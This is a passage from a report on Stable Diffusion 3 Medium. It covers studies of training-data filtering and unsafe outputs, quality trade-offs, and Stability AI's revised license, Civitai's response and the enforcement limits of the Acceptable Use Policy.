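The unsafe outputs that remained at 0% might have come from unsafe training pictures that LlavaGuard had missed. To test this, the researchers kept only pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, which discarded another 14.7% of the collection. Unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. When the researchers trained instead on 1.5 million real web pictures filtered with LlavaGuard, the rate was 23.1%.

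In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder, which they thought had learned unsafe associations in its earlier training on web-scale data. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder altered to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. But in a further test for the revised version, removing the difference between safe and unsafe prompts from the original encoder's output did not help. They now think the image generator itself combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures.

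Child-safety experts have the same worry about models that can draw both children and adult nudity. Friedrich and colleagues did not test for child sexual abuse material, and could not have done so legally. But their results make it hard to argue that a model is safe just because its training data were clean.

The benefit of filtering also shrank after fine-tuning. The researchers used about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had rated safe. The filtered model's share of unsafe outputs still rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and its advantage over the unfiltered model fell from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3, likely because the extra training made all outputs more realistic, including the unsafe ones. Stability AI fine-tuned SD3 Medium on attractive pictures before releasing it, and users have fine-tuned it since, so much of the filter's benefit may have been lost unintentionally.

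None of these figures are for SD3 Medium. The first version of Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of released models also included Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL but no version of Stable Diffusion 3. On SD3 Medium's download page, one user complained that the model "allows the generation of NSFW photos" (Vasture, 2024, *Ethical issue(s)*). If that is right, the safeguards in the weights are incomplete, but a single complaint can't show how often they fail.

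### Whether filtering has to cost quality

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, which seems to weaken the critics' case. They used three standard scores. FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, was 28.1 with the filter and 27.9 without (lower is better). CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was 0.261 with the filter and 0.260 without. ImageReward, which predicts people's preferences, was −1.226 with the filter and −1.191 without. The filtered model had the lowest ImageReward of the seven main models, but the difference was small.

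These scores are averages over 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, and none of them measures whether people have the right number of arms and legs. If few of the captions describe people lying down, a model could ruin most pictures of them without changing the averages much.

The filter was also mild. About 42% of the 96,000 pictures it removed contained nudity or sexual content. Those roughly 40,000 pictures made up only 0.5% of the collection. By contrast, Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion 2 had "dramatically" reduced the number of people in its training data. The experiment's training pictures also came from other AI generators, including Midjourney and FLUX, which had already learned to draw bodies from their own data. The experiment shows that a light filter can improve safety without lowering average quality. It doesn't show what a heavy filter does to anatomy, which is what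 critics of SD3 Medium complained about.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5

In July 2024 Stability AI promised a much improved model "in the coming weeks". In October it announced Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a picture of a woman lying on grass. According to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass*, the company conceded that SD3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". According to its model card, the new model was also trained on filtered data.

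So a model trained on filtered data can draw the scene, which counts against the belief that a model must train on pornography to learn anatomy. The filter used for SD3 Medium may still have been at fault, because Stability AI may have since loosened it, as it did between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, added pictures of the missing poses, or changed the training in some other way.

The picture also isn't good evidence about whether the model's size caused the problem. Engadget's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows your prompts more closely* reported that the new family's Medium version has 2.5 billion parameters. That is only slightly more than its predecessor has, so if the new version reliably draws people lying down, size was probably not the main problem. But a company picks its best pictures for an announcement, and a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts can supply one. Since both Medium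 models are public, anyone could run the grass prompt a few hundred times on each and count the correctly drawn bodies. That would measure the improvement, but tracing it to the filter would require records that only Stability AI has.

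## The license and how it was revised

Stability AI needed the license for SD3 Medium to earn money and to bind users to the Acceptable Use Policy. The company was reportedly running out of cash and looking for a buyer, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). The policy is the only safeguard that still applies legally when people run the weights on their own machines. The first version of the license was so poorly received that Stability AI replaced it after 23 days.

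### The terms of June 2024

Research and personal use were free under a non-commercial license. To download the weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, users had to click "Agree" and enter a name, an email address and a country. Stability AI also made them acknowledge that commercial use required a separate license.

Small businesses could buy a Creator License. As The Decoder reported, it started at $20 a month and was open to companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, less than $1 million in investment and fewer than 1 million monthly users. The license capped output at 6,000 images a month. Larger businesses had to arrange an Enterprise License with Stability AI.

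The image cap was by far the tightest limit for anyone running the model as a service. A site with 1,000 users who each made ten images a day would have used up its monthly allowance on the first day. A site close to the limit of 1 million users could have offered each user about one image every 14 years.

### Civitai's ban and the Open Model Initiative

On 17 June Civitai announced a "temporary" ban on all SD3 models and all models trained on SD3-generated images. 404 Media reported that Maier, Civitai's head, thought the license gave Stability AI too much power over both kinds of model.

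The second kind worried Civitai because SD3 images could spread easily. On Civitai's reading, if a user trained an add-on for an older model on 10,000 pictures and 100 of them came from SD3 Medium, the add-on would fall under the SD3 license, although it contained none of SD3's weights. Civitai would also have had trouble telling which of its users' uploads were affected.

Maier feared that a new owner might hold these rights in a year's time and force creators to take their models down or pay "hefty fees". Stability AI's finances made a sale a real possibility. Later that month, the company received what 404 Media called a "lifeline" from investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

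Kent Keirsey, the founder of the image-generation company Invoke, accepted that Stability AI had to find revenue but objected to the license over ownership. He read it as treating fine-tuned versions of SD3 as derivative works that would not belong to the people who made them. He argued that the point of open-source AI for professionals is that "you own your intellectual property".

In late June, Maier, Keirsey and the anonymous creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, founded the Open Model Initiative to promote openly licensed models. In their announcement, they complained of "restrictive, non-commercial license agreements" and poor capabilities. 404 Media noted that the group was then mostly a chat server, with plans to set up a governance framework and collect feedback from users.

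### What changed on 5 July

Stability AI conceded that the commercial license had "caused some confusion and concern" and replaced it with the Community License. The new license allows free commercial use up to $1 million in yearly revenue (Stability AI, 2024). It removes the limits on investment and the number of users, and Stability AI confirmed that the cap on images is gone too.

The revenue limit applies to a business's total income, including income unrelated to the model, plus the income of companies under the same control. Using the model for internal operations also counts as commercial use. A restaurant group with $2 million in sales would therefore need an Enterprise License to illustrate its menus with SD3 Medium.

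Commercial users below the limit pay nothing but must register with Stability AI. Anyone who distributes the model, a modified version, or a product that uses either must include a copy of the license and display "Powered by Stability AI".

The revised license clearly addressed Keirsey's complaint. As between users and Stability AI, users own the derivative works they create, though Stability AI still owns the original model. Users also own the images they generate, as far as the law allows.

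The July license did not resolve Civitai's main worry. It still defines a derivative work to include any model "based on or derived from the Model or the Model's output", so a model trained on an SD3 Medium image is a derivative work, although the image itself is not. The definition sets no minimum share of such images, so the add-on with 100 SD3 pictures among its 10,000 would apparently still be covered. The main change for the add-on's creator is that they could now sell it without paying Stability AI, as long as they stayed under the revenue limit.

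The license also forbids using the model or its images to create or improve any other "foundational generative AI model". Stability AI's *Select a license* explains in its Q&A that this means a new model architecture. Fine-tuned versions and LoRAs don't count, and users may train one LoRA on the output of another. But a group like the Open Model Initiative could not use SD3 images to help train a new model of its own design.

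### What stayed the same

The license is still revocable, and users must still delete the model and everything derived from it when the license ends. The deletion rule already appears in the December 2023 text of the non-commercial license kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, an archive of software licenses.

Under the July terms, Stability AI may terminate a license if the user breaks any of its conditions. The license ends automatically if the user sues the company claiming that the model or its images infringe the user's intellectual property, or on the day the user's yearly revenue passes $1 million. A user who passes that limit must then ask for an Enterprise License, which Stability AI may grant "in its sole discretion".

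Read literally, the license lets a growing business own its fine-tuned model, but once the business passes $1 million, it has to delete that model unless Stability AI agrees to a new license, at a price the business doesn't know in advance. The company has been more lenient in its public statements. In July 2024 it promised users that it would "never ask you to delete" images or fine-tuned models, even if they never pay, as long as the license applies to them and they don't clearly break its rules. It has also written that turning away a new enterprise customer would not fit its goals. But the promise doesn't cover businesses that have outgrown the license, and neither assurance is in the agreement.

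Stability AI's guidance also differs from the agreement on research. The company tells users that pure research is free whatever an organisation earns, but the agreement ends "any licenses" once revenue passes the limit. A large company's lawyers would probably want written clarification.

Civitai's ban did not last. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) shows that SD3 Medium was available in the site's image generator by July 2025, although add-ons and other derivatives of Stability AI's main models had seen "very limited use" there.

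Three invented users show who gained from the revision:

| User | June 2024 | From 5 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who shares fine-tuned models for free | Free | Free, with no need to register |
| Studio with $400,000 in revenue and $3 million in outside funding | Enterprise License, because of the funding | Free, but must register |
| Firm with $2 million in revenue | Enterprise License | Enterprise License |

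The studio gains the most from the revision. The hobbyist pays nothing under either version, but the new one would let them start selling images or models without buying a Creator License. Nothing important changes for the firm.

### The Acceptable Use Policy since 2024

The Community License incorporates the Acceptable Use Policy "as may be updated from time to time", so Stability AI can change what people may do with a model they have already downloaded.

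Stability AI revised its acceptable use policy on 31 July 2025. The new *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits sexually explicit content, including anything "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". Civitai described this prohibition as new. The prohibition covers legal pornography made by consenting adults for their own use. The policy does not mention plain nudity, so an ordinary artistic nude may still be allowed.

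The policy expressly applies to people who run the weights on their own machines. It also forbids them from intentionally bypassing safeguards "established within Stability Technology". If that phrase includes safeguards trained into the weights, then fine-tuning SD3 Medium to restore its ability to generate sexual images would breach the policy even before the user generated any.

In 2024, Maier worried that whoever held the rights might one day force creators to take down their work. A year later, a change to the use policy led Civitai to take down its users' images, a milder outcome that involved no new owner or fees.

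Stability AI has revised the policy at least once more. By November 2026 it was posting the July 2025 text as a previous policy. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy*, a page from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a version dated 30 September 2026. The clauses it quotes, including those on biometric data and hateful content, match the 2025 wording. None of them covers adult sexual content, so the page doesn't show whether that rule has changed again.

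SD3 Medium is still under the Community License of 5 July 2024, together with whichever version of the use policy is current. The questions and answers on the company's licensing page mention "Stable Diffusion 3 2B", the 2-billion-parameter model, but the list of included models at the top has only the newer 3.5 family. This could matter one day, because the agreement defines the models it covers as those on a web page that Stability AI can edit.

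### Whom the license can bind

According to the agreement, anyone who uses or distributes the model accepts its terms. But clicking "Agree" records only the first download, and people can enter a false name or get a copy from someone who leaves out the license. Stability AI would have to show in court that a person who never saw the terms was bound by them, or that its intellectual property covers the weights, which is an unsettled question.

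The company would also have to notice the breach. It can find explicit images posted publicly, but without provenance labels it may be hard to show which model made them, and it never sees images that people keep private.

The penalty is weak too. In the policy, Stability AI warns that "if we learn" of a violation, it may suspend or end access to its products and services. Losing access matters to customers of the hosted service, but someone who already has the weights doesn't need it. The license does require them to delete their copies, but the company can't check whether they have.

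The license works best on businesses that can be identified and have something to lose. It is least effective against someone who secretly makes abuse images of children, because a person already risking prison is unlikely to be deterred by a breach of contract. The victims are not parties to the license.

Stability AI does not appear to have published any case in which it ended someone's license for misusing SD3 Medium. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

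Civitai's response in July 2025 is the best evidence that the policy has any effect. The site removed Stability AI's core models, including SD3 Medium, from its own generator, along with 563 add-ons and other derivatives. It also deleted all sexual or otherwise adult images made with these models, fewer than 6,000, and banned new ones. Civitai made these changes to "remain compliant" a day before the policy took effect, apparently without Stability AI having to sue anyone.

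That is a real result, and it came from the kind of business a license can reach. But the 563 derivatives stayed available for download, so anyone could still use them at home. Civitai also noted that the new restrictions did not affect SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5, long a favorite for explicit images. Both remained fully usable for adult images on the site.
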